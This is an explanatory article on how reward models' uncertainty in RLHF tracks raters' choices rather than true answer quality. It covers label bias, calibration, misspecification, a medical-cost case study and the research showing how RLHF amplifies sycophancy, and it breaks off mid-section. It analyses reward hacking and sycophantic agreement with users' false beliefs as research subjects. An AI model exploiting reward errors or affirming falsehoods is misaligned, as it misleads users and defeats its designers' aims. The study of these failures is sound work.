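# Uncertainty about a proxy and uncertainty about the true objective

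## What does a reward model's uncertainty refer to?

Developers train a reward model on people's judgments so that it can score another system's outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used method for shaping how large language models answer, people compare pairs of answers and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Some reward models also give an uncertainty estimate for each score, which engineers use to decide where to collect more judgments and when to distrust a high score. This estimate is about which answer the raters would choose, but people can easily mistake it for uncertainty about which answer is better.

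Suppose a thousand raters compare two answers to the same question. The first is correct but opens with a hedge, and the second is wrong but states its conclusion flatly. Seven hundred choose the wrong answer, and thousands of other raters split the same way on similar pairs. A reward model trained on these choices will score flat statements above hedged ones with little uncertainty, because the evidence about what raters choose is plentiful and consistent.

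These numbers are invented, but real reward models behave much like this. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most near the top of the public rankings, on questions with known answers. They began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and left others plain. All five models tended to score a plain wrong answer above a hedged one that was also wrong. When the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

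The raters are a likely source. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models answer more or less assertively, then compared the errors crowdworkers reported with their own annotations. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), though this may be because better answers sound more assertive.

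Raters' preference for confident answers seems to be mostly a dislike of hedging. In the datasets that *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined, raters penalized weakening phrases but did not favor extra emphasis. The preference also varies between groups of raters. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found that expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered an answer's win rate by 14% in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset, and that being definitive raised it by 8% among Reddit users. In a third dataset, PRISM, asserting definitive opinions lowered the win rate by 8%. They had removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their figures reflect how much raters like confidence and do not show that anyone chose it over the truth.

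Let x be an answer to a given prompt, and let v(x) be its value under the *true objective*, which is what the designers or users want the system to achieve, judged by the standard they would use to correct a label. A *label* y is one recorded judgment, in this case a choice between two answers, and the *labeler* is the person, model or procedure that produces it. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity on which the system trains in place of v(x). In RLHF, the proxy is the reward model's score, r(x). The seven hundred choices for the wrong answer are inconsistent with v(x) in the sense that designers who looked at them would correct them.

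In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that there is always a v(x) for a label to depart from. RLHF relies on the assumption that each rater holds a preference and that the task captures it, but decades of survey research show that people answer questions on which they have no settled opinion. This matters little for questions of fact. For a question such as whether an answer is harmful, however, v(x) may itself be vague, which may account for part of the apparent gap between the label and the objective.

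### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability of choice:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimizing the average of −log P(the choice that the rater made).

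In the pair above, 70% of raters chose the flat wrong answer. If the model gives both answers the same score, the average loss per comparison is 0.693. If it scores the wrong answer 2 points higher, the loss rises to 0.727, because the 30% who disagreed now add much more to it. The loss is lowest, at 0.611, when the gap is 0.85, which is the gap at which the model predicts that 70% of raters will choose the wrong answer. So the best-fitting scores reproduce the raters' frequencies, and v(x) does not enter the calculation.

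The probabilities in this formula depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves them unchanged. For this reason, *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, adds a term to the training loss that pulls scores toward zero. Without it, the scores of models trained on the same data could differ by meaningless constants, and that spread would look like uncertainty.

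The same work describes a reward model's uncertainty as uncertainty about the "true underlying reward". Mathematically, this is the function r that generates the recorded choices through the Bradley-Terry formula, though the phrase could be misread as v(x). If raters systematically punish hedging, the "true" reward in this sense is lower for hedged answers too.

### Uncertainty about labels

A *posterior* is the probability distribution over hypotheses after updating on data. In the example, each hypothesis is a possible share of raters who prefer the flat answer. Any share from 0 to 100% may seem possible beforehand, but after raters choose the flat answer 700 times out of 1,000, about 95% of the probability lies between 67% and 73%. For a full reward model, the hypotheses are settings of the network's parameters, each of which implies a score for every answer. In both cases, the posterior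 probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives to the observed labels. A hypothesis therefore becomes more probable by predicting the labels well, whether or not the labels are right.

Statisticians know this limit from trials and population studies. For those settings, *A Pragmatic Framework for Bayesian Utility Magnitude-Based Decisions* (2025) notes that a standard posterior covers only sampling uncertainty under the assumed model. The posterior accounts for systematic bias only if the analyst gives that bias its own parameters and priors, and an ordinary reward model has no such parameters.

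The uncertainty that remains comes in two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the labels themselves: even someone who knows that exactly 70% of raters prefer the flat answer cannot say what the next rater will do. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, here about whether the share is 70% or 68%. The usual decomposition splits the variance of a label accordingly:

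Var(y) = Var over hypotheses of the expected label + average over hypotheses of the label's variance

The first term is epistemic uncertainty and the second is aleatoric. With a thousand raters, a choice coded as 0 or 1 and no strong prior, the first is about 0.0002 and the second about 0.21. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is disagreement among raters, which polling more of them won't remove. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the limiting case, in which someone who knew the label distribution p(y|x) exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty at x, even if that distribution gave weight to several labels. By this definition, epistemic uncertainty can be zero even when 70% of the labels favor a wrong answer.

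The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which counts as aleatoric until someone measures the coin's physical state. Similarly, some of the 30–70 split might turn out to come from two groups of raters with different habits. The standard Bradley-Terry setup treats the reward as a fixed function and puts all the randomness in the choice, so all uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic. Some researchers also add noise to the reward.

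Many textbooks and papers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition fails unless it specifies which data. In the proof's construction, all training examples come from one region, where labels are fair coin flips. The query concerns a second region, where the label equals a hidden bit. Data from the first region carry no information about that bit, so one full bit of uncertainty remains no matter how many of those examples are added, but a single label from the second region removes it.

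Whether raters' choices track correctness is similarly hidden. More choices from the same raters may not reveal it, but an independent check of the answers could. Young's predictor includes the hidden bit among its hypotheses, so its uncertainty covers that bit. A standard reward model does worse because it has no variable for the gap between r(x) and v(x), so its reported uncertainty leaves the gap out.

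Uncertainty estimates can be wrong even about the labels. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, show that when a model systematically misses the pattern in its data, common methods count the resulting error as aleatoric noise and keep the epistemic estimate low. But the model's error is measured against the distribution that generated the labels, so a model without this fault would predict the raters perfectly and still rank the flat wrong answer first.

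### Calibrated to what?

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when she forecast a 70% chance of rain. Researchers measure a reward model's calibration by sorting its predictions into bins and comparing the average prediction in each bin with the share of cases in which the predicted event happened. The average discrepancy is the expected calibration error, which stayed below 0.1 in the main comparisons in *RewardUQ*.

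The event in that measurement is a recorded preference. Calibration is always measured against some recorded outcome, and the result can depend on which outcome is used. Suppose a reward model gives the flatter answer a 70% chance of being chosen in each of 1,000 pairs. Raters choose it in 700 of them, so the calibration error is zero. The designers then check the same pairs carefully and find the flatter answer better in only 400. If the 70% is read as the probability that the answer is better, it is off by 30 percentage points.

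### Three ways for a label to be wrong

Some differences between labels and the true objective can do much more damage than others. Suppose answers are rated on a ten-point scale, where the hedged correct answer has a true value of 8 and the unhedged wrong answer has a true value of 5.

| Error in the ratings | Average for hedged, correct | Average for flat, wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5 | +3 |
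| Random noise, many raters | 8 | 5 | +3 |
| Constant offset: 1 point too generous | 9 | 6 | +3 |
| Item-dependent: −2 for hedging, +2 for flat assertion | 6 | 7 | −1 |

*Random noise* averages out. One tired rater gives the correct answer a 6, another gives it a 10, and the mean over many raters returns to 8. In pairwise choices, noise also pulls the fitted scores closer together, but it doesn't change their order. If 90% of attentive raters would choose the better answer but a tenth of all raters click at random, the observed share choosing it falls to 86% and the fitted gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.2 to 1.8.

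A *constant offset* does not average out, because every rater may share it, but comparing two answers cancels it. An offset that depends only on the prompt, such as generosity toward easy questions, also cancels when both answers are to the same prompt. Either offset would matter in a system that acts on absolute scores, such as one that shows users only answers rated above 7.

*Item-dependent error* neither averages out nor cancels. It depends on features that differ between answers to the same prompt, and if it is large enough, it reverses their order. *Label bias* is the general name for errors that do not average out, including constant offsets, but only item-dependent error teaches a system to prefer the worse answer.

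In practice, this kind of uncertainty is hard to tell from noise. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from two datasets, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. These raters' inconsistency looks like noise, but if it were noise that cancels out, removing them should have changed far fewer verdicts.

Equating bias with epistemic uncertainty and noise with aleatoric uncertainty would also be a mistake. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) warns physicists against a similar one, because "statistical" and "systematic" describe where an uncertainty comes from, while "aleatoric" and "epistemic" describe its nature, so an uncertainty from either source can be aleatoric or epistemic.

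### Why uncertainty looked like a safeguard

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A system that searches hard for outputs with high proxy scores will find some that deserve their scores and some whose scores are too high. Searching harder tends to increase the share of outputs that are scored too high.

In RLHF the result is called reward hacking. As training proceeds, the language model moves toward answers unlike those the raters saw. The reward model's scores for these answers are unreliable, and some are far too high. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) describes the natural remedy, which it calls pessimism and which lowers the reward wherever the reward model is uncertain, for instance where several separately trained models disagree. Overrated answers then earn less reward, so training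 pushes the language model toward them less.

This relies on the reward model being uncertain where it is wrong. Hahami and colleagues make it a condition that the variance track true epistemic uncertainty. That may roughly hold for strange answers far from the training data. But the flat wrong answer lies in the middle of the data, and thousands of raters have endorsed answers like it, so the penalty on it will be close to zero.

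A reader may therefore want an uncertainty estimate to answer either "How sure am I what the rater would say?" or "How sure am I that this is good?" For the pair of answers above, the reward model's estimate for the first question is 70%, give or take three points. Using that estimate to answer the second requires an assumption about how the raters' choices relate to correctness, which the choices alone do not provide.

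## Why does more labeled data make a biased model more confident?

The simplest assumption connecting labels to the objective is that a label equals the true value plus random noise. Anyone who reads a reward model's uncertainty as uncertainty about quality is making some version of it. To see what happens when it is false, suppose that raters score a single answer whose true value is v, and that each score is

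y = v + b + noise

Here b is the label bias, and the noise has mean zero and standard deviation s. The model assumes that b = 0. Suppose that the noise is normally distributed, that the model uses the correct value of s, and that it starts from a flat prior, which treats every value of v as equally plausible.

After n scores, the posterior for v is a normal curve centered on the average score, with standard deviation s/√n. But the average score itself tends toward v + b, so its expected squared distance from v is

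b² + s²/n

The posterior variance includes only the second term. As the number of scores grows, that term shrinks toward zero, but b² doesn't change. For b = 0.5 and s = 1, the values are as follows.

| Scores | Reported standard deviation | Actual error (root mean square) | How often the 95% interval contains v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 92% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 83% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 48% |
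| 100 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 | practically never |

The last column comes from a short calculation. A 95% interval extends 1.96 reported standard deviations to either side of the average score, so it contains v with probability

Φ(1.96 − b√n/s) − Φ(−1.96 − b√n/s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The bias enters only through b√n/s, its size in reported standard deviations. A bias ten times smaller therefore does the same damage after a hundred times as many labels. With b = 0.05, the interval contains v 48% of the time at 1,600 scores and 0.1% of the time at 10,000.

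More labels reduce the estimate's error from 1.12 to 0.50, so someone who only wants a best guess has no reason to throw labels away. But the reported uncertainty shrinks faster than the error. At 100 scores the error is about 5 times the reported standard deviation, and at 10,000 it is 50 times. The interval is still calculated correctly. At every n, it contains v + b, the average that an endless supply of such raters would give, 95% of the time.

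When a model compares two answers, a constant offset cancels, so b stands for the error in the gap between them. In the ten-point example above, the hedged correct answer is truly 3 points better than the flatly stated wrong one, but biased raters put it 1 point behind on average. Suppose individual ratings of the gap have a standard deviation of 3, and the observed average also puts the correct answer 1 point behind. After 9 ratings, a model with a uniform prior gives the wrong answer an 84% chance of being better. After 100 ratings, it gives that answer a 99.96% chance.

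Hiring more raters reduces errors that vary from one rater to the next. Suppose b is zero, but raters have personal offsets with a standard deviation of 0.5, and ten raters give 1,000 scores each. Their offsets leave an error of about 0.16 in the average, but a model that treats the 10,000 scores as independent gives an error of 0.01. A hundred raters giving 100 scores each would cut the actual error to about 0.05 with the same number of labels. Hiring more raters from the same pool would not remove the error caused by a habit they all share.

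### What a biased label is worth

The same formula gives an exchange rate between biased and unbiased labels. An average of m unbiased scores has an expected squared error of s²/m. Setting this equal to b² + s²/n and solving for m gives

m = 1 / (1/n + b²/s²)

However large n becomes, m never exceeds s²/b². With b = 0.5 and s = 1, that limit is 4, so even unlimited biased scores of this kind give no better an estimate of v than four unbiased ones would.

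Polling for the 2016 US presidential election is a real example, as many forecasters were confident of the wrong result. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) made a rough guess that the polls of the final weeks had together reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. He also assumed that everyone who responded did so honestly, but that Trump's supporters were 0.1 percentage points less likely to respond than other voters. He based this difference on a comparison of a large 2016 survey with the actual vote.

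A tenth of a point matters here because only 1% of voters responded. In a tied race, the pooled sample would put Trump at 47.5%, an error of 2.5 points, while the textbook margin of error for 2.3 million responses is about 0.06 points. In the notation above, b is 2.5 points and s is 50 points (the standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer in a tied race), so the limit s²/b² is 400. Meng's result follows: the 2.3 million responses have the same expected squared error as a simple random sample of about 400 people. When data are biased, collecting more makes us surer of a wrong answer, a phenomenon Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

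Meng points out that small samples offer some protection against bias because their intervals are wide. When the bias is smaller than two standard errors, a nominal 95% interval still contains the truth about half the time or more, but it almost never does once the bias exceeds five standard errors.

The bias in the polling example comes from who responds, and every recorded answer is correct. This makes it milder than label bias in one respect. Meng shows that the error of a sample average is exactly

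ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between responding and the answer given, f is the share of the population that responded, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population. If everyone responds, f is 1 and the error disappears. Raters who punish hedging would go on punishing it even if they rated every answer that a language model could produce. Meng sets wrong answers aside as a harder problem that needs strong assumptions and knowledge of the subject.

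Neither bias can be determined from the data it distorts. Meng notes that a sample contains no direct information about ρ, because everyone in it responded. He could calculate ρ for 2016 only because the true result was known after the election.

### Uncertainty without labels

A reward model has to score answers that no one has rated, so its uncertainty must vary from answer to answer. A Gaussian process is a standard method for this, and one of the few in which the posterior has an exact formula. It treats the scores of all possible answers as jointly normal. A function k(x, x′), called the kernel, gives the prior covariance between the scores of two answers, which is high for similar answers and near zero for unrelated ones. After raters have labeled a set of answers X, the posterior variance of the score at x is

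k(x,x) − k(x,X) [K + s²I]^(−1) k(X,x)

The first term is the variance before any labels, and the second is how much the labels reduce it. In the second term, k(x,X) lists the covariances between x and each labeled answer, k(X,x) is the same list as a column, K holds the covariances among the labeled answers, and s²I adds the noise in each label.

The labels y do not appear in this expression. They enter the posterior mean, which is k(x,X)[K + s²I]^(−1)y when the prior mean is zero. *Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), points out that, with the kernel and noise level fixed, the variance depends only on which answers have labels. Adding 2 to every label, or replacing the labels with random numbers, would change the predicted scores but not the reported uncertainty.

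Suppose the prior variance and s are both 1, and raters score one answer 100 times. The standard deviation for that answer drops from 1 to 0.10. For a second answer, whose score has a prior correlation of 0.8 with the first, it drops to 0.61. For an unrelated answer, it stays at 1. If s is fixed, these figures are the same whether the raters are careful or careless.

This is convenient in robotics. *Learning a Spatial Field in Minimum Time with a Team of Robots* (2019) notes that, once the measurement locations are known, a planner can compute the uncertainty at every point of the environment before any robot takes a reading. A sensor that reads too high would therefore not change the map of uncertainty. *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* (2026) states that the posterior covariance between two points does not depend on the observed values either. The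 variance of the difference between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, so a Gaussian process's uncertainty about which of two answers scores higher, measured as the spread of that difference, also does not depend on the labels.

The formula measures how well the labeled answers cover the neighborhood of x, which can be useful. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) computed Gaussian-process uncertainty from a reward model's embeddings, the lists of numbers the network uses to represent each answer. This uncertainty tended to rise as the estimated reward diverged from the "golden" reward used as the reference. But answers in a style that raters habitually overrate can have thousands of labeled neighbors, so their uncertainty can be low even when their estimated reward is too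 high.

### How labels do affect the estimate

In practice, engineers seldom fix the kernel and the noise level in advance. They usually choose the settings that make the observed labels most probable, by maximizing

log p(y|X) = −½ yᵀ[K + s²I]^(−1)y − ½ log|K + s²I| − (n/2) log 2π

Here y does appear in the first term, so the labels influence the settings and, through them, the reported uncertainty. The effect can be large. In an example from *Regression*, the data's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, but the best-fitting noise level rises to 0.89 if the kernel makes the function vary too slowly and falls to 0.00005 if the kernel lets it vary too quickly.

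But the fitted settings reflect how the labels vary, not whether they are right. With a single answer, for example, an analyst who doesn't know s estimates it from the distance between each score and the average score. Every score contains v + b and so does the average, so b cancels and the estimate of s is the same as it would be without bias. If the raters share a shortcut, such as marking down every hedge by the same amount, they may also agree more closely. The estimate of s then falls, and the interval around the wrong value narrows.

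With many answers, a bias can also look like a genuine pattern. A penalty that grows steadily with the number of hedges is a smooth function of the answer, so a Gaussian process learns it as part of the score. When the prior mean is zero, shifting every label by a constant can change the fitted settings, because functions with larger swings fit larger labels better. The reported uncertainty may then rise, but a bias that pulled the labels closer to zero could just as easily lower it.

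With binary choices, the labels affect the model's uncertainty in another way. The Bradley-Terry model has no exact formula for the posterior, so people often use the Laplace approximation, a normal curve with the same peak as the posterior and the same curvature there. *RewardUQ* describes reward models that apply it to a small part of the network, such as the final linear layer. The curvature measures how fast the fit worsens as the scores move away from their best values. If the model gives the first answer in a comparison a probability p of winning, that comparison's curvature with respect to the gap in scores is p(1 − p), whichever answer the rater chose.

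The choices therefore affect the uncertainty only by moving p. For a single pair with n choices and no strong prior, the standard deviation of the fitted gap is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)). With a thousand raters, this is 0.063 if they split evenly and 0.069 if 70% choose either the flat wrong answer or the correct one. If careful judges would have split evenly and bias produced the 70%, the bias moved the fitted gap by 0.85 but the reported standard deviation by only 0.006. A bias that turned a true 70% into an even split would have made the model slightly more certain.

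Some methods use this curvature to decide which labels to collect. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses the Fisher information, a classical measure of how much information a dataset provides about a model's parameters. Its inverse gives the covariance of the estimates in large samples. The paper scores a set of comparisons by the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, so the best set is the one that most reduces the joint uncertainty about the parameters. Choosing labels this way saves money when they are sound, but if they share a bias, the model needs fewer of them to become unjustifiably confident.

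A similar caution applies to measures of reliability that come from the posterior. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, study comparative judgement, in which teachers rank essays by comparing them in pairs. They propose a measure that compares the spread of the essays' estimated scores with the remaining posterior uncertainty and needs no correct ranking for reference. In their simulations, the measure rose as the rankings became more accurate. With moderate noise, replacing 30% of the outcomes with random choices had little effect on the rankings.

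If all the teachers preferred longer essays, more comparisons would average out their random choices but not that shared preference. Each new comparison would still reduce the posterior uncertainty. The reliability measure of Jayasinghe and colleagues could then rise as it did in the simulations, while the ranking converged to a mixture of quality and length.

### When no hypothesis fits the labels

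In the examples so far, some setting of the model describes the labels perfectly. A value of v + b reproduces the scores, and a gap of 0.85 reproduces the 70% share. The model has learned the labels correctly, but they are the wrong target. A different problem, which statisticians call misspecification, occurs when no setting of the model can reproduce the labels.

The Bradley-Terry model, for instance, cannot represent a cycle of preferences. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer answer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. This can happen when groups of raters with different priorities are pooled together. No three scores can produce these choices, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. The model fits best when all three answers have the same score, which predicts an even split for each pair. With a thousand choices per pair, the estimated gap between any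 two scores is 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The model therefore gives high confidence that raters are indifferent, even though they have a clear preference in every pair.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, established in general where the posterior goes in such cases. Let P₀ be the distribution that actually generates the labels and P the distribution that some hypothesis implies. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from P₀ is

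average over labels drawn from P₀ of log(P₀(y) / P(y))

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. As labels accumulate, the posterior concentrates near the hypothesis with the smallest divergence, even if that hypothesis is false. The theorem requires that the prior give enough probability to hypotheses near this one and that the set of hypotheses not be too complex.

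In ordinary updating, each label multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the label's probabilities under them. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer the flat answer, but the model allows only a share of 50% or 60%. Each label then adds an average of 0.061 to the natural logarithm of the odds in favor of 60%, which is the difference between the two hypotheses' KL divergences from the true distribution. Starting from even odds, a hundred labels typically bring the odds to about 430 to 1, and a thousand bring them above 10²⁶ to 1, so the model becomes almost certain of 60% even though the true share is 70%.

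Minimizing this divergence is the same as minimizing the expected log-loss, which reward models are trained to minimize. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) infers from pairwise choices how much weight a user persona gives to each of several rewards. Its posterior concentrates on the weights with the lowest expected log-loss, which are the true weights when the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

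Misspecification can distort both the center and the width of a credible interval, a range that holds a stated share of the posterior probability. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, explain that the closest parameter value generally has no real-life interpretation. In the cycle, there is no true gap between A and B for an interval to contain. The width can also be wrong because it is calculated from the model's assumptions about noise, while the actual scatter of the estimate depends on the real noise. If a model fixes s at 1 and the labels have a standard deviation of 2, its 95% intervals contain the average label only 67% of the time. Wu and Martin note that coverage can be arbitrarily far from the stated level.

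Some misspecification is harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a regression that wrongly assumes normally distributed noise can still recover the right function. *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) reviews simulations in which the posterior settled on a mixture of hypotheses that came closer to the data than any one of them, rather than on the closest single hypothesis, as Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem describes. This can happen when a mixture of the model's hypotheses is not itself one of its hypotheses.

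One way to correct the interval's width is to raise the probability of the labels to a power η below 1 before updating, so that each label counts for less. In the example with the wrong noise level, η = 1/4 doubles the reported standard deviation and restores 95% coverage. Wu and Martin compared four methods of choosing η from the data. The one that tunes coverage directly tended to do best, though in some of their examples the misspecification was too severe for any of the four methods.

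These methods are designed to cover the parameter that best fits the labels. Bochkina observes that statisticians usually assume this is the parameter of interest, and label bias breaks that assumption. With b = 0.5 and s = 1, as at the start, keeping the reported standard deviation as large as the bias would require η = 4/n, which means treating any number of labels as if there were four. Choosing that value also requires knowing b, and an analyst with information about b would do better to put a prior on it.

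A misfit to the labels is at least easier to notice than a bias in them. New choices from the same raters would split 70–30 where the model of the cycle predicts 50–50, whereas a model that has learned b predicts new labels well. A richer model can also fix misfit. For example, a model that scores pairs of answers directly can represent a cycle. Jiménez and colleagues list five sources of epistemic uncertainty, including the error that remains because no available hypothesis fits. They note that this error vanishes for networks flexible enough to represent any function. But such a network would also reproduce the raters' penalty on hedging more exactly.

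## Where have labels been shown to differ systematically from the goal?

Finding a label bias requires measuring the same cases both with the label and with something much closer to the true objective. Usually nobody makes the second measurement. American hospitals are an exception because they record both how ill their patients are and how much their care costs.

### Medical costs and medical needs

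Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a typical one. At the hospital they studied, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the program, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctors, who decided whether it would help.

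The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, without the patient's race, to predict total medical spending in the next year. Spending was therefore the label, but the stated goal was to find people with complex health needs. Obermeyer and colleagues linked scores from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients to their claims and medical records. The claims showed each patient's actual costs, and the medical records showed the number of active chronic conditions, blood pressure and laboratory results.

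| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The scores were well calibrated for cost. Black and White patients with similar scores differed in cost by only 3 or 4%. But at the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score.

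Both results can hold because an illness costs less when the patient gets less care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than white patients. Possible reasons include difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in doctors, and discrimination by doctors. Because the shortfall was larger for Black patients, it moved them down the list. A more accurate predictor of cost would have had the same problem.

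Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer ranking to estimate how many places were affected. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new predictors with the same inputs and method, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each predictor ranked highest.

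| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three predictors did reasonably well on all the outcomes, including those they had not trained on. A developer who compared them only on cost would have picked the first one and noticed no problem. Yet the share of Black patients in the top group was nearly twice as high with the last label as with the first.

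The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health, keeping the inputs and training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

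Doctors' review increased the share of Black patients among those enrolled only slightly, to 19.2% from the 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions instead would have raised the share to 26.9%.

Whether cost was the wrong label depends on what the programs are for. Saving money is one of their aims, and the Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. For a purchaser who wanted only a spending forecast, the cost labels had no bias. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a program would ideally enroll the patients who would benefit most, and health systems assume these are the sickest.

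A count of diagnoses may also miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor, so the real gap may be larger than the measured one. Laboratory results are less affected by this problem, and they also show that Black patients had more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anemia at a given score.

Obermeyer and colleagues report standard errors for their own comparisons but no uncertainty for the algorithm's individual scores, so the algorithm's confidence about the patients it ranked too low is unknown.

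### Raters who reward agreement

Most answers from a language model can't be checked against anything like a medical record, but researchers can write prompts to which they know the right answer. Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that the answer is probably yes. It would be wrong to agree, but a correction may be less welcome. The tendency to affirm what users believe, even when it is false, is called sycophancy.

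Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how such a tendency gets from the raters into the language model. They start with a prompt that contains a false belief and with the answers that a base model, meaning the model before RLHF, might give to it. Some of these answers agree with the user and others correct the user. Take every pair with one answer of each kind, and let p be the probability that a rater chooses the agreeing one. The bias for this prompt is

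B = average over these pairs of log(p / (1 − p))

If raters split evenly on every pair, B is 0. If 70% of them choose the agreeing answer on every pair, B is 0.85, the same as the score gap in the hedging example.

The bias is toward whatever the user believes. An answer that agrees with the user can be rated too highly whether the user thinks a policy failed or succeeded. A dataset with equal numbers of prompts from both sides can therefore still train a reward model to favor agreement.

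If comparisons are unlimited and choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the fitted scores of any two answers differ by log(p / (1 − p)). The average score of the agreeing answers therefore exceeds that of the correcting answers by B, so the learned reward favors agreement on average if and only if B is positive.

B can be negative even when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, but the tenth is so obsequious that it wins only 1%. Raters choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but B is −0.09 because the logarithm gives the rare, lopsided losses so much weight.

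Real choices seldom fit the formula exactly. Let ε be the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities for these pairs, and suppose that the true and predicted probabilities all lie between δ and 1 − δ. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap in average reward is at least

B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

For example, if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, the second term is 0.22. A bias of 0.22 corresponds to raters choosing agreement about 56% of the time, and any larger bias is then certain to produce a reward that favors agreement. If the fit is poor enough, the reward can have the wrong sign. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is 0.32 but the fitted reward slightly favors correction.

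### How training enlarges the bias

A preference of 70% among raters can produce a language model that agrees far more often than 70% of the time. RLHF usually rewards the model for high scores and penalizes it for moving away from the base model. If β is the weight on the score relative to that penalty, the ideal result of training is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

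Suppose that every agreeing answer scores 0.85 above every correction. The formula then gives the following shares of agreeing answers.

| β | Base model agrees 30% of the time | Base model agrees 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 70% | 5% |
| 5 | 97% | 41% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that training has little to amplify when the base model already assigns high probability to the correct facts. This holds in the second column while β is small, but strong optimization can still make a rare behavior common.

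The average gap reliably predicts the direction of change only when β is small. At larger values, the highest-scoring answers matter more. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99 in 100 corrections score 0 and the remaining one scores 3. The agreeing answers have the higher average, and training at β = 1 makes them more common. At β = 3, the few corrections that score 3 have enough weight to make agreement rarer than it was in the base model.

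Shapira and colleagues tested how often the condition holds in practice. They took questions from standard factual benchmarks and added either a user's mistaken guess or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

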